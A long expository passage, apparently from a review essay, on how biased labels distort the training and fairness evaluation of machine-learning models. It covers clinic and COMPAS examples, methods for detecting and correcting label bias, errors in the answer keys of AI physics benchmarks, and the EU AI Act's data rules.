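In the clinic, 600 of the 1,000 patients in each group are ill, but doctors record only 300 of the 600 cases in group B. As a result, a model that is given each patient's group classifies everyone in A as ill and everyone in B as healthy.

| | A, by the records | B, by the records | A, in truth | B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients classified correctly | 60% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
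| Patients who are ill | 60% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Ill patients the model finds | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model is wrong about 600 patients in group B and 400 in group A, so it serves B worse. But a test that uses the recorded labels makes the model appear to work better for B.

A better model that predicted 0.60 for both groups would classify 60 percent of B correctly but match the records for only 30 percent of B. A developer comparing the two models on held-out records would therefore keep the one that leaves B untreated.

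Checking the probabilities doesn't help either. In the second row of the table, the model predicts 0.30 for B and the records list 30 percent of B as ill, so its predictions look perfectly calibrated.

The true positive rate, in the last row, is the same by the records as in truth because the model can't distinguish the ill patients whom doctors missed from the ones they recorded. A developer who checked this measure would see that something was wrong, but might attribute it to B's apparently lower rate of illness. In practice, doctors often miss the less obvious cases, and a model trained on their records tends to miss them too. If a model finds 270 of the 300 recorded cases in B but only 30 of the 300 unrecorded ones, its true positive rate is 90 percent by the records but 50 percent in truth.

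### Fairness checks on biased labels

Many fairness checks test whether a score means the same thing in every group. Mhasawade and colleagues ran this kind of check on synthetic patient records. Obermeyer and colleagues had released the records to mimic the data in their study of health spending. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model to predict spending without using race. At the same score, white patients had higher spending, but Black patients had more chronic conditions.

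A developer who looked only at spending would conclude that the scores were too low for white patients. A common remedy is to add race to the inputs. When Mhasawade and colleagues did so, spending evened out at the 55th percentile of the score, the lower of the hospital's two cut-offs, but the gap in chronic conditions widened.

The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, also rests on labels that may be biased. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had classified Black people as high-risk more often than white people. Critics of the report replied that the scores were well calibrated, because Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how many reoffenders would have to go uncaught to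 change that conclusion.

COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of calibration that used recorded arrests. It would fail the same test on actual reoffending if 20 more white defendants had reoffended without being caught, all at level 8 of the ten-level score, where the recorded gap between the races was largest. If the uncaught reoffenders at each level could number at most a tenth of the recorded ones, it would take 30 such defendants for COMPAS to fail.

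Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate the risk that white offenders would be arrested again. The records listed 13,552 white reoffenders. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being arrested, or about 7 percent of the new total, the tool could be well calibrated for actual reoffending.

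These figures show how few hidden reoffenders could change the result, not how many there are. Fogliato and colleagues placed the hidden reoffenders at the scores where they would change the result most. For simplicity, they also assumed that nobody was arrested for a crime they did not commit and that every Black reoffender was caught. Spreading 20 hidden reoffenders across all ten score levels would have much less effect. But once hidden reoffenders made up 7 percent of white defendants, COMPAS might fail a different test of calibration, whatever their scores.

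Some people attribute the unequal error rates that ProPublica found to unequal rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues considered the case where the two groups reoffended equally often, which would mean that 12 percent of white defendants reoffended without being caught. For most ways of distributing these uncaught reoffenders across the scores, the two groups' error rates would differ more than they do in the records.

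A measured gap can even shrink while the true gap grows. In their work on image segmentation, Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines in some of the women's labels for photographs of faces. When they altered half of the women's labels, the gap in accuracy between men and women was 11.4 points measured against the altered labels and 5.5 points measured against the originals. When they altered three quarters, the gap fell to 10.0 points against the altered labels but rose to 17.0 against the originals. A developer with only the altered labels would think the model had become fairer. In their study of breast tumours, Parikh and colleagues call this kind of mismeasurement the "Biased Ruler" effect and warn that many medical datasets use partly automated outlines as ground truth.

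### Measuring the target again

The most direct way to check labels for bias is to measure the target another way. Suppose the clinic gives a blood test to a random sample from each group, and the test is wrong for one person in five. It will find illness in about 56 percent of each group, while the records show 60 percent for A and 30 percent for B. Even a poor test can expose the bias, as long as its errors don't depend on the group.

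If the second measurement's errors depend on the group, it may repeat the mistake in the labels. A test that missed half the cases in group B and none in group A would agree with the records. The pulse oximeter would be a bad choice for such a check because it misses low oxygen more often in Black patients.

Mhasawade and colleagues worked out what a second measurement can show about the target when the target causes it, as illness causes an abnormal blood test. If the second measurement's errors don't depend on the group, and patients with the same score differ by group on that measurement, they must also differ by group on the target. But a difference on the target may not show up in the measurement, because noise can hide it. In a simulation with two unbiased measurements, the noisier one showed a smaller gap. Their approach needs at least one unbiased measurement, and they leave open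 how a developer without one could recognise a biased label.

The sample should be random too. Hospital records already contain many blood tests, but only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

When no instrument can measure the target, developers can have people label a sample again. The clinic might choose 50 patients recorded as healthy from each group and ask new doctors to examine them without seeing the earlier diagnosis or the model's prediction. Three sevenths of the patients recorded as healthy in B are ill, so accurate doctors would find about 21 cases among the 50 from B and none among the 50 from A. These 100 examinations would be enough to show that the labels are biased, but estimating the model's accuracy precisely would take more.

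Doctors checking the diagnoses have to examine the patients, because rereading a file that leaves out a symptom would lead to the same diagnosis. The sample also has to include cases that nobody has questioned, such as the job postings that Farahat's language model had not marked as remote. The new labellers must not repeat the old ones' mistakes. A second set of crowd workers probably would if they didn't know a tweet's dialect either.

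Careful labeling is expensive, so developers have to decide where to use it. Ceccon and colleagues recommend saving scarce, high-quality data about disadvantaged groups for testing, because adding it to the training data often brings little improvement. They also advise collecting several different labels for the same target.

### Signs of bias in the data itself

Several methods look for label bias without measuring the target again. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, a set of measures for describing a dataset. The one for label bias, called the Separation Difference, rests on how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Let R(g, h) be the chance that a random positive case from group g gets a higher score than a random negative case from group h. With an advantaged group a and a disadvantaged group d, the measure is the average of two differences:

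½ [R(a, d) − R(d, a)] + ½ [R(a, a) − R(d, d)].

If annotators have marked some of d's positive cases as negative, the model still gives those cases high scores because they resemble other positive cases, so it seems to rank d badly. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately flipped labels and found that the measure rose with the share of flipped labels in almost all their datasets, though the rise on Compas was barely noticeable. They give no threshold above which the measure is too high, so it is mainly useful for comparing datasets.

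The Separation Difference also doesn't distinguish biased labels from a real difference between groups. In the clinic, every patient in A scores 0.60 and every patient in B scores 0.30. Recorded cases in A therefore always outscore supposedly healthy patients in B, so R(A, B) is 1, while recorded cases in B never outscore supposedly healthy patients in A, so R(B, A) is 0. Ties within each group count as ½, which makes the Separation Difference 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if only 30 percent of B were ill and doctors had recorded every case, because the records would be the same. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell such situations apart.

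Influence functions trace a model's mistakes back to particular training examples. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, estimate how the loss on a test case k would change if a training case j counted slightly more:

influence of j on k ≈ −∇Lₖ · H⁻¹ ∇Lⱼ.

Here ∇L describes how the loss on one case changes when the model's adjustable numbers change slightly, and H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained model. A positive result means giving j more weight would make the prediction for k worse. Jørgensen and colleagues averaged each training case's influence over all the test cases the model got wrong, and treated high averages as signs of a wrong label.

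They first tried this on handwritten fours and nines, after relabelling 20 percent of the nines in the training data as fours. At one threshold, the method picked out almost 90 percent of the wrong labels and only 0.4 percent of the correct ones. It did much worse on chest X-rays, where they had changed 20 percent of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The wrong labels still had higher influence on average, but many correct ones also scored high. For one misread X-ray they examined closely, only three of the ten most harmful training images had a wrong label. This may be because they calculated H only for the network's last layer, as the full calculation would have been too large.

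The method starts from the model's errors on the test set, so it depends on correct test labels. Jørgensen and colleagues altered only the training labels. If the test set also contained nines labelled as fours, a model that correctly classified one of those images as a nine would appear to be wrong. The method would then identify the correctly labelled nines in the training data as the cause.

Parikh and colleagues estimate the rate and direction of errors in image outlines without needing clean labels. They train a model on some of the images and have it outline the rest, then look for pixels where its confident predictions differ from the label. Suppose the labelled outline and the model's outline together cover 4,000 pixels. The label includes 100 pixels that the model confidently places outside the object and leaves out 300 that it confidently places inside. The suspected error rate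 is 400/4,000, or 10 percent, and the direction is (100 − 300)/4,000, or −5 percent. The minus sign means the labelled outline is probably too small.

This method worked well on the faces when the bias was moderate. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the suspected error rate was 15.0 percent for women and about 3 percent for men, and the direction for women was −6.1 percent. With all of the women's outlines shrunk, the direction weakened to −2.9 percent even though the bias was greater, because the model had learned to draw women's outlines too small. The method therefore works best when many of the affected group's labels are still correct.

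On photographs of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 27.2 percent for darker skin and 13.9 percent for lighter skin before the researchers altered anything. The gap could reflect real label bias, but lesions on darker skin may also be harder for a model to outline. Parikh and colleagues describe their results as signs of possible bias rather than estimates of the true error, and recommend that experts check them. A developer can use the measures to choose which images to relabel first, but still has to relabel them to find out whether the original labels are wrong.

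### Wrong answers in the answer key

Wrong test labels also distort comparisons between the most capable AI models. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions with an answer key, and errors in the key put the best models at a disadvantage. If 10 percent of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90 percent, while a model whose answers all match the key scores 100 percent.

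In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the physicists attributed 194 to a wrong key or a faulty question, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. In one grading mistake, an automatic grader gave no credit for the rope tension P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. One faulty question left out a convention, and the two possible readings gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

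On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark, the model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the audit. This increase depends heavily on the auditors' judgement, because they removed 86 of the 202 questions. If the model had scored nothing on those 86, removing them alone would have raised its score to about 82 percent. The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and liquids, is stronger. The auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grader. The model's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

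For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. Such an audit can find correct answers marked wrong, but it misses mistakes that the model shares with the answer key, because those answers were marked right. The reviewers also saw the model's answers, so the relabelling was not blind. The problem extends beyond physics. Ansari and colleagues cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. They also warn that training models to score well on faulty benchmarks may reinforce mistakes and penalise correct reasoning.

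*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from leading specialists, each of which would typically take a specialist up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with the model's. GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, and no model solved the remaining problem.

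The model could expose these mistakes because it had not learned from the experts' solutions, which were unpublished. The clinic's model learned from the same records that would be used to test it, so its answers match their errors. Numerical answers also helped, because two people who independently make mistakes in a long calculation will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Agreement between a model and an expert on such a number is therefore good evidence that both are right, and much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no diagnosis. Chandra and colleagues note that some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, and in those cases the expert and the model may not have been fully independent.

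### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Ceccon and colleagues quote this duty and point out that the rules don't specify how to carry it out in practice. A developer might believe they had met the requirement by comparing a model only with its recorded labels, but this check would have missed the problem in the clinic.

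The duty does not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the sector-specific laws in Annex I.

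The amendment also makes it easier to compare groups, which usually requires knowing each person's group. A new Article 4a lets developers process sensitive personal data to address bias, if this is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the earlier permission covered only providers of high-risk systems.

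## Correcting for biased labels

A developer who discovers that labels are biased may still be unable to replace them. Re-examining 100 patients can expose the bias, but re-examining all of a clinic's past patients may cost too much or come too late. Several methods therefore keep the biased labels and change the training to compensate, but all of them need a fact or assumption that the records do not contain.

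### Running the errors backwards

The simplest correction needs to know how often the labelling process errs. As before, t is the true rate of illness among patients with given inputs, r is the recorded rate, m is the share of ill patients whom doctors miss, and a is the share of healthy patients whom they record as ill. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, write r as a linear function of t when the error rates differ between groups. Solving it for t gives

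t = (r − a) / (1 − a − m).

For the clinic's group B, r is 0.30 and a is 0, so t = 0.30 / (1 − m), and someone has to supply m to calculate t.

| Assumed miss rate | Corrected probability | Does the clinic treat B? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | no |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | yes |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | yes |

The decision changes at a miss rate of 0.4. The records rule out miss rates above 0.7, which would give a probability above 1, but they fit every lower rate equally well. A small error in *a*, the rate at which healthy patients are recorded as ill, also matters. If doctors miss half the cases and record one healthy patient in ten as ill, the corrected probability is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50, exactly at the cut-off.

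The correction also magnifies chance errors. With 100 patients, the recorded rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.5 doubles that error.

Developers can build the same correction into the loss. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, do this with separate error rates for each group. Let L(ill) be the penalty for a prediction if the patient is ill, and L(healthy) the penalty if the patient is healthy. With a miss rate of 0.5 and no false diagnoses, each patient recorded as ill contributes 2L(ill) − L(healthy), and each patient recorded as healthy contributes L(healthy). For the 1,000 patients in B, the total is

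300 × [2L(ill) − L(healthy)] + 700 × L(healthy) = 600 × L(ill) + 400 × L(healthy),

which is the loss that correct labels would have given.

Wang and colleagues tested loss correction on the Adult census data after flipping between 15 and 55 percent of the training labels, depending on sex and income class. They required all their models to have similar error rates for men and women. On unaltered test labels, a model trained without correction was 76.1 percent accurate. Correcting the loss with the true label error rates raised accuracy to 81.2 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for a model trained on unaltered labels. When the researchers instead estimated the label error rates from the altered labels, accuracy was 76.0 percent, no better than without correction, although the gap between men and women did shrink.

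Wang and colleagues also applied the correction to the Adult dataset without adding any label errors. Accuracy fell from 83.8 to 77.0 percent and the gap between men and women grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points, presumably because the method estimated errors that were not there. They warn that "correcting" accurate labels could create more inequality.

Their estimates come from a model trained on the recorded labels. A label is treated as suspect when the model confidently predicts the other class. This method cannot work for B, because B's records fit miss rates of 0 and 0.5 equally well.

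Newer estimators face the same problem. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that errors depend only on the true class and that each recorded label is more likely for its own class than for any other. Miss rates of 0 and 0.5 both satisfy these conditions. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) estimates the rates with a model trained on a part of the data it treats as clean, which helps only if that part is clean. Error rates may also vary between patients, as *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) allows. If they do, a single miss rate for B would overcorrect some patients and undercorrect others.

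### Reweighting the examples

A developer who doesn't know the error rates may still believe that the groups are equally ill. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2020) turns such a belief into weights for the training examples.

They imagine a labeller who tries to be accurate but favours some groups. Of all the ways of labelling that contain a given amount of bias, the labeller's is the one closest to the truth, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities. If the bias is a difference in how often groups get positive labels, it follows that the labeller multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Undoing the bias means multiplying the odds by the inverse factor, k, which the method finds by trial and error:

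1. Train a model with equal weights on all examples.
2. Compare the group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
3. If the group's rate is too low, raise k. Positive examples from the group get weight k/(1 + k), and negative ones get 1/(1 + k).
4. Train again with the new weights, and repeat. Jiang and Nachum used 100 rounds.

If the model predicts probabilities, the clinic ends up with k = 3.5. The 300 patients in B recorded as ill each get a weight of 7/9, and the 700 recorded as healthy each get 2/9. The weighted share of ill patients is then 233/389, or 0.60, the same as in A. This result is right because the two groups are equally ill. If only 30 percent of B were actually ill, the method would still produce the same weights and a share of 0.60, and the clinic would treat people in B who should not be treated.

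Even when two groups have the same true average rate, the label errors may not take the form that reweighting assumes. Suppose half of group B has mild symptoms and a 0.20 probability of illness, and the other half has severe symptoms and a probability of 0.80. Doctors miss half of B's cases, so the recorded rates are 0.10 and 0.40. If group A has an average rate of 0.50, reweighting B to match it multiplies B's odds by about 3.7, which gives 0.29 and 0.71. B's average is now correct, but both predictions are wrong, because missed diagnoses do not change everyone's odds by the same factor. A clinic that treats patients above 0.5 would still make the right decisions, but one that treats patients above 0.25 would wrongly treat the mild cases.

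Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of cases count more than others. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way will approach the true probabilities as data grows, provided those probabilities vary smoothly with the inputs. Both results assume that the labeller behaves as described and that the weights are already right, and neither shows that the trial-and-error procedure will find those weights. With ten inputs, halving the general bound on the error also requires about 17 million times as much data, though Jiang and Nachum give a better bound for data with a simpler structure.

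In their clearest test, they changed a random 20 percent of the training labels for pictures of handwritten digits to "2". Ordinary training on these labels gave 88.2 percent accuracy on correctly labeled test pictures. Reweighting raised this to 97.0 percent, close to the 97.9 percent from training on correct labels. But they had told the method to predict "2" for a tenth of the pictures, a figure they knew from the correct labels.

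Their tests on real data provide less evidence about label bias. On the Adult dataset, making the rates of positive predictions more equal raised the error, measured against recorded labels, from 14.2 to 16.5 percent. The error could have risen either because the method corrected biased labels or because it overrode accurate ones.

### A fairness rule that repairs the model

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, found that a fairness rule can sometimes undo label bias without estimates of weights or error rates. Their rule is equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups. The classifier is trained to make as few errors as possible on the recorded labels while satisfying this rule.

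The analysis assumes that two groups, A and B, have equal shares of real positives. It also assumes that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and errs at the same rate, η, in both groups and for every kind of case. The only labelling errors randomly turn positives in B, the disadvantaged group, into negatives. Such errors leave the true positive rate unchanged, so the best classifier still satisfies the rule of equal true positive rates on the biased records. To satisfy that rule, a classifier that rejects everyone in B would have to reject everyone in A as well, which would increase its errors on A's correct labels.

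In the clinic, with 1,000 patients in each group, treating everyone gives 400 recorded errors in A and 700 in B, or 1,100 in total. Treating nobody gives 600 and 300, or 900. Treating only A would give 700, but the rule forbids it. Training therefore produces a model that treats nobody, and A's 600 ill patients lose their treatment without any benefit to B.

If B has only 400 patients, treating everyone gives 680 recorded errors and treating nobody gives 720, so the clinic correctly treats everyone. It switches to treating nobody when B makes up a third of the patients, the same point at which a model without group information switched. Because the rule forces the same decision on both groups, the clinic treats everyone only if A's labels outweigh B's.

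When mislabelling is the only problem and doctors miss a share m of B's cases, the condition for success is

(1 − w)(1 − 2η) + w[(1 − η)(1 − 2m) − η] > 0,

where w is B's share of the population. If B makes up at most a quarter and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, the rule works however many of B's positives are mislabelled, short of all of them. This is a strong result for a small group, though it assumes unlimited data.

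Sharma and Deshpande proved a version for data of any kind. It guarantees the right decision only where the true probability is far enough from ½, and it still assumes that the best classifier for these clear cases satisfies equal opportunity. They also found that recovery can fail when bias accumulates. Suppose B is a quarter of the clinic's patients, and each round of record-keeping loses a tenth of the cases still on record. By the formula above, equal opportunity works for ten rounds and fails from the eleventh.

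Blum and Stangl compared the rule with a simple form of reweighting that makes positives equally common in both groups. In the clinic, this reweighting uses the same factor of 3.5. It works when mislabelling is the only problem but can fail when cases are also missing. Suppose group B has 100 qualified job applicants and 300 unqualified ones, the same proportions as group A. Two thirds of the unqualified applicants never enter the data, and assessors mark half of the qualified ones as unqualified. The records then show 50 qualified people out of 200, which is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier in this example.

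### When the rule makes things worse

These results depend on which way the labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues considered two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has labels flipped at random in both directions. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, the men's labels are correct, and 30 percent of the women's labels are flipped. A perfect model would find every recorded positive among the men but only 70 percent among the women, because the other 30 percent are really negative, so it would break the rule. A model that treats the two groups alike can satisfy the rule only by predicting positive equally often for real positives and real negatives, which is no better than guessing.

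In an experiment on the Adult dataset, 30 percent of the women's labels were flipped, and the model was then required to have equal true positive rates for men and women. Accuracy fell from 80.4 to 73.0 percent for men, whose labels were unchanged, and from 91.6 to 88.3 percent for women.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for how unfair a model can be when it looks fair on the recorded labels. The formula is doubtful because it assumes that, among people with the same recorded label, the model's predictions are unrelated to the true label. A good model violates this assumption. Their method for correcting fairness constraints relies on the same assumption, but the corrected loss does not.

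Liao and Naghizadeh (2023), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out which fairness rules still hold on the true labels after a model is trained to satisfy them on biased ones. If qualified people in the disadvantaged group are mislabeled as unqualified, true positive rates remain equal across groups but false positive rates do not. The reverse happens when unqualified people in the advantaged group are mislabeled as qualified. Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions, still holds under both kinds of error. Equalized odds is generally violated under either, because it requires both true and false positive rates to match.

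A fairness rule can hold despite biased labels even when the decisions are wrong. For example, a clinic that treats nobody satisfies equal opportunity. Liao and Naghizadeh likewise show that when qualified people in the disadvantaged group are mislabelled as unqualified, applying the fairness rules raises the selection threshold for both groups.

They still found a practical benefit to fairness rules. In an experiment with American credit scores, they lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black applicants by up to half. Even at fairly low levels of bias, a lender that maximised its expected profit would have excluded Black applicants entirely. Every fairness rule they tested prevented this. On the Adult dataset and on German credit data, models with a fairness rule were sometimes more accurate on unaltered labels than models without one.

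Blum and Stangl considered demographic parity inadequate for recovering the best classifier, but Sharma and Deshpande later derived conditions under which it succeeds. A developer choosing a fairness rule needs to know the direction of the labelling errors and have good reason to think the groups are equal in the relevant respect.

### Inferring cleaner labels

Some methods try to work out what each label should have been. *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi, 2023) fits a model in which the recorded label is a distorted version of a hidden "fair" label, assumed to be independent of group. On synthetic data, a simple classifier trained on the biased labels correctly predicted 60.6 percent of the true labels. Training on the inferred labels raised this to 72.0 percent, almost the same as training on the true ones.

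Anchlia and Choi had no true labels for COMPAS or Adult, so they compared the inferred labels with the recorded ones. The two matched 98 percent of the time for COMPAS and 97 percent for Adult, which Anchlia and Choi take as a reason for confidence. But a method that changed nothing would match 100 percent of the time. *GFLC* (2025) also corrects labels, and it aims for demographic parity, so it relies on a similar assumption about groups.

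Adriaensen and colleagues let the developer state a different assumption about the label errors. In one experiment, they trained a model to recognise slightly open mouths in photographs of faces, where the original labels were unreliable. Training on cleaned labels improved a combined measure of misses and false alarms by about 10 percent. Their method achieved part of that gain with the original labels by assuming that errors depended on whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones and whether the picture was blurry. Using all three features worked much better than using one. These features correlate with the labelling errors, but a developer without cleaned labels would have to guess that.

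### Choosing examples with an outside model

Another approach trains only on examples whose labels are rated as plausible by a separate model that wasn't trained on them. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP as that separate model. At each step, the method selects 32 of 320 photographs for training. Broadly, it favors photographs that the new model still gets wrong but whose labels CLIP rates as plausible. The new model can still learn from these, and CLIP is less likely to rate a wrong label as plausible.

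They tested the method on photographs of celebrities labelled for heavy make-up, after adding label bias at a rate of 40 percent. Training on randomly chosen photographs gave 81.0 percent accuracy, and their method gave 85.2 percent. CLIP, which had helped choose the examples for their method, reached only 61.6 percent on its own.

CLIP's knowledge may not be the main reason for the gain. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CLIP's usual image network with two other models, which were right 52 and 64 percent of the time, the final accuracy changed by less than one point. Much of the gain may come from a term in the selection rule that pushes predictions to be independent of group. That is a questionable goal for heavy make-up, which women in the photographs presumably wear far more often than men. A perfect classifier would then show a large gap between the sexes, so a smaller gap is not clearly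 an improvement.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the added bias may have affected the test labels too. On a second set of faces, CLIP's own accuracy fell from 90.8 to 83.2 percent when the added bias rose from 20 to 40 percent. CLIP had not trained on those labels, so its accuracy on a fixed set of clean test labels should not have changed. If the bias did affect the test labels, the scores partly measure agreement with biased labels.

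This method gets its outside information from the captions CLIP was trained on, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can pass on its own biases. Captions may help identify a wrongly labelled face, but the clinic would need an outside model trained on similar patients with more reliable diagnoses.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) argues that reweighting and loss correction rely on strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels. It proposes restricting the model's inputs instead.

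## When a model departs from its labels

Two results count against the claim that biased labels lead to biased output whatever the modelling technique. Restricting a model's inputs changes its predictions even when the labels stay the same, and a large pretrained model can become more accurate than the source of its labels.

### Inputs that make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that a useless input can harm a model when the labels are biased. Many developers assume it does no harm, so they give a model every input they have. Their assumption is sound if the labels are clean, or if they differ from the target only by noise unrelated to the inputs.

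Suppose police make arrests for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, and defendants from both commit six offences a year on average. One defendant from each neighbourhood was arrested twice last year. The one from the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed about four offences, and the other about eight. If both move halfway back to the average, they will commit five and seven offences next year, leading to 2.5 and 1.75 arrests on average. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood therefore ranks the first defendant as the greater risk, though the second will commit more offences. A model that uses only past arrests gives them the same score, which is closer to the truth.

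The general result is an equation. Let s be the best prediction of the label from the usual inputs X and an extra input Z. Adding Z changes the average squared error on the target by

E[Var(Ỹ | X)] − E[Var(Ỹ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(s, Y | X)].

The first two terms together measure how much Z improves predictions of the label, and they add to the error on the target. The last term measures whether the new predictions correlate with the target among people who have the same X. If the labels are clean, this term outweighs the other two, so Z can only help. But the term may be zero or have the wrong sign when the labels are biased, and then the developer should leave Z out, even though the model will score worse on the recorded labels.

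In the clinic, groups A and B are equally ill, so by the equation, the model's predictions are more accurate when it leaves out group membership. The average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities halves, from 0.045 to 0.0225. But the clinic then treats nobody, as the earlier example showed, so a smaller error does not guarantee better decisions.

For the 25,918 felony cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Leaving out the district improved predictions of the simulated crimes if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but worsened predictions if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest records cannot show which is true, so a developer needs a view about how likely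 these people are to reoffend before choosing the inputs.

The study of health spending trained two models to predict future costs from the synthetic patient records. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses. It also selected more Black patients. Both models learned from the same biased label, but dropping inputs changed which patients the model averaged together.

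### An admissions experiment

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel tested a practical way to decide which inputs to keep. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and made biased copies, raising each man's score and lowering each woman's by a random amount that averaged b points. They varied b from 0 to 2.5. At 2.5, the labels favour men by an average of 5 points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17.

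Developers often convert documents into text embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent what a text contains, before feeding them to a model. Isley and colleagues left gender out of the inputs, but it could still be inferred from the embeddings of essays, letters and CVs. A model trained to guess gender from them rated a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 99.6 percent of the time. They then trained a model on the biased scores and used it to admit the top 20 percent of applicants. The share of women admitted fell as b rose and was effectively zero at b = 2.5. The average original score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women.

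To measure the bias directly, they rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predictions. They proved that the average gap between the two versions is

g + 2bd,

where g is the gap for a model trained on the original scores and d is how far the rewriting moves the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. With the embeddings d was 0.91 and g was −0.64, so at b = 2.5 the formula puts the male version about 3.9 points ahead. It applies to any method that accurately predicts the average label from the given inputs. Two other kinds of model showed much the same pattern, which is what the claim about modelling techniques would lead one to expect.

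Replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones did not solve the problem. When Isley and colleagues tried it, a model could still rank a man above a woman 81.3 percent of the time using the remaining text.

For their own method, they worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 criteria based on what the officers were looking for, such as grades in calculus, seniority at work and how strongly a referee recommends the applicant. Language models rated every application on these criteria, and the ratings replaced the embeddings. The ratings contained little information about gender, with a score of 61.7 percent. The gap between the male and female versions stayed close to zero at every level of bias. The admitted classes were the strongest of any method tested, judged by the original scores, and also the most balanced. On earlier grades and standardised tests, the method did about as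 well as the alternatives, though not always better.

Giving the model the embeddings as well as the criteria brought the bias back. The combined model generally matched the biased scores more closely and the original scores less closely, in line with the result of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues.

The experiment suited the method because the added bias depended only on gender, and the criteria came from the scoring guide the officers had used, so they covered nearly everything behind the original scores. Isley and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which the biased labels rewarded applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of them men. Degree subject was one of the criteria, so the model learned the bonus. It still treated male and female versions of an application alike, so a developer who checked only by swapping names and pronouns would not have detected the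 bias. The model also admitted more women than the embedding model did, but the quality of its classes declined as the bonus grew and eventually fell below that of the embedding model's.

### Skewed output from fair scores

A model trained on the original scores, with no bias added, rated the female version of an application higher (g = −0.64 ± 0.56), though the estimate is rough. The officers do not seem to have favoured women. Among applicants who were alike on the criteria, men scored 0.17 points higher, which could be chance.

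Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something the officers valued and women more often had. For instance, if officers reward public service but the embeddings contain little information about it, a model can partly compensate by favoring signs that a person is a woman. Models that also used the criteria had almost no such skew, which supports this explanation.

The same thing could have happened with Amazon's hiring tool. It may have lacked information about a relevant qualification that men in the records more often had. The word "women's" would then predict rejection even if every past decision had been fair. Isley and colleagues offer this as a possible alternative to the usual account, which is that the tool penalised the word because past hiring decisions were biased. Outsiders can't test this explanation without Amazon's data. If a missing input was the cause, correcting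 the labels would not supply it.

### Students that beat their teachers

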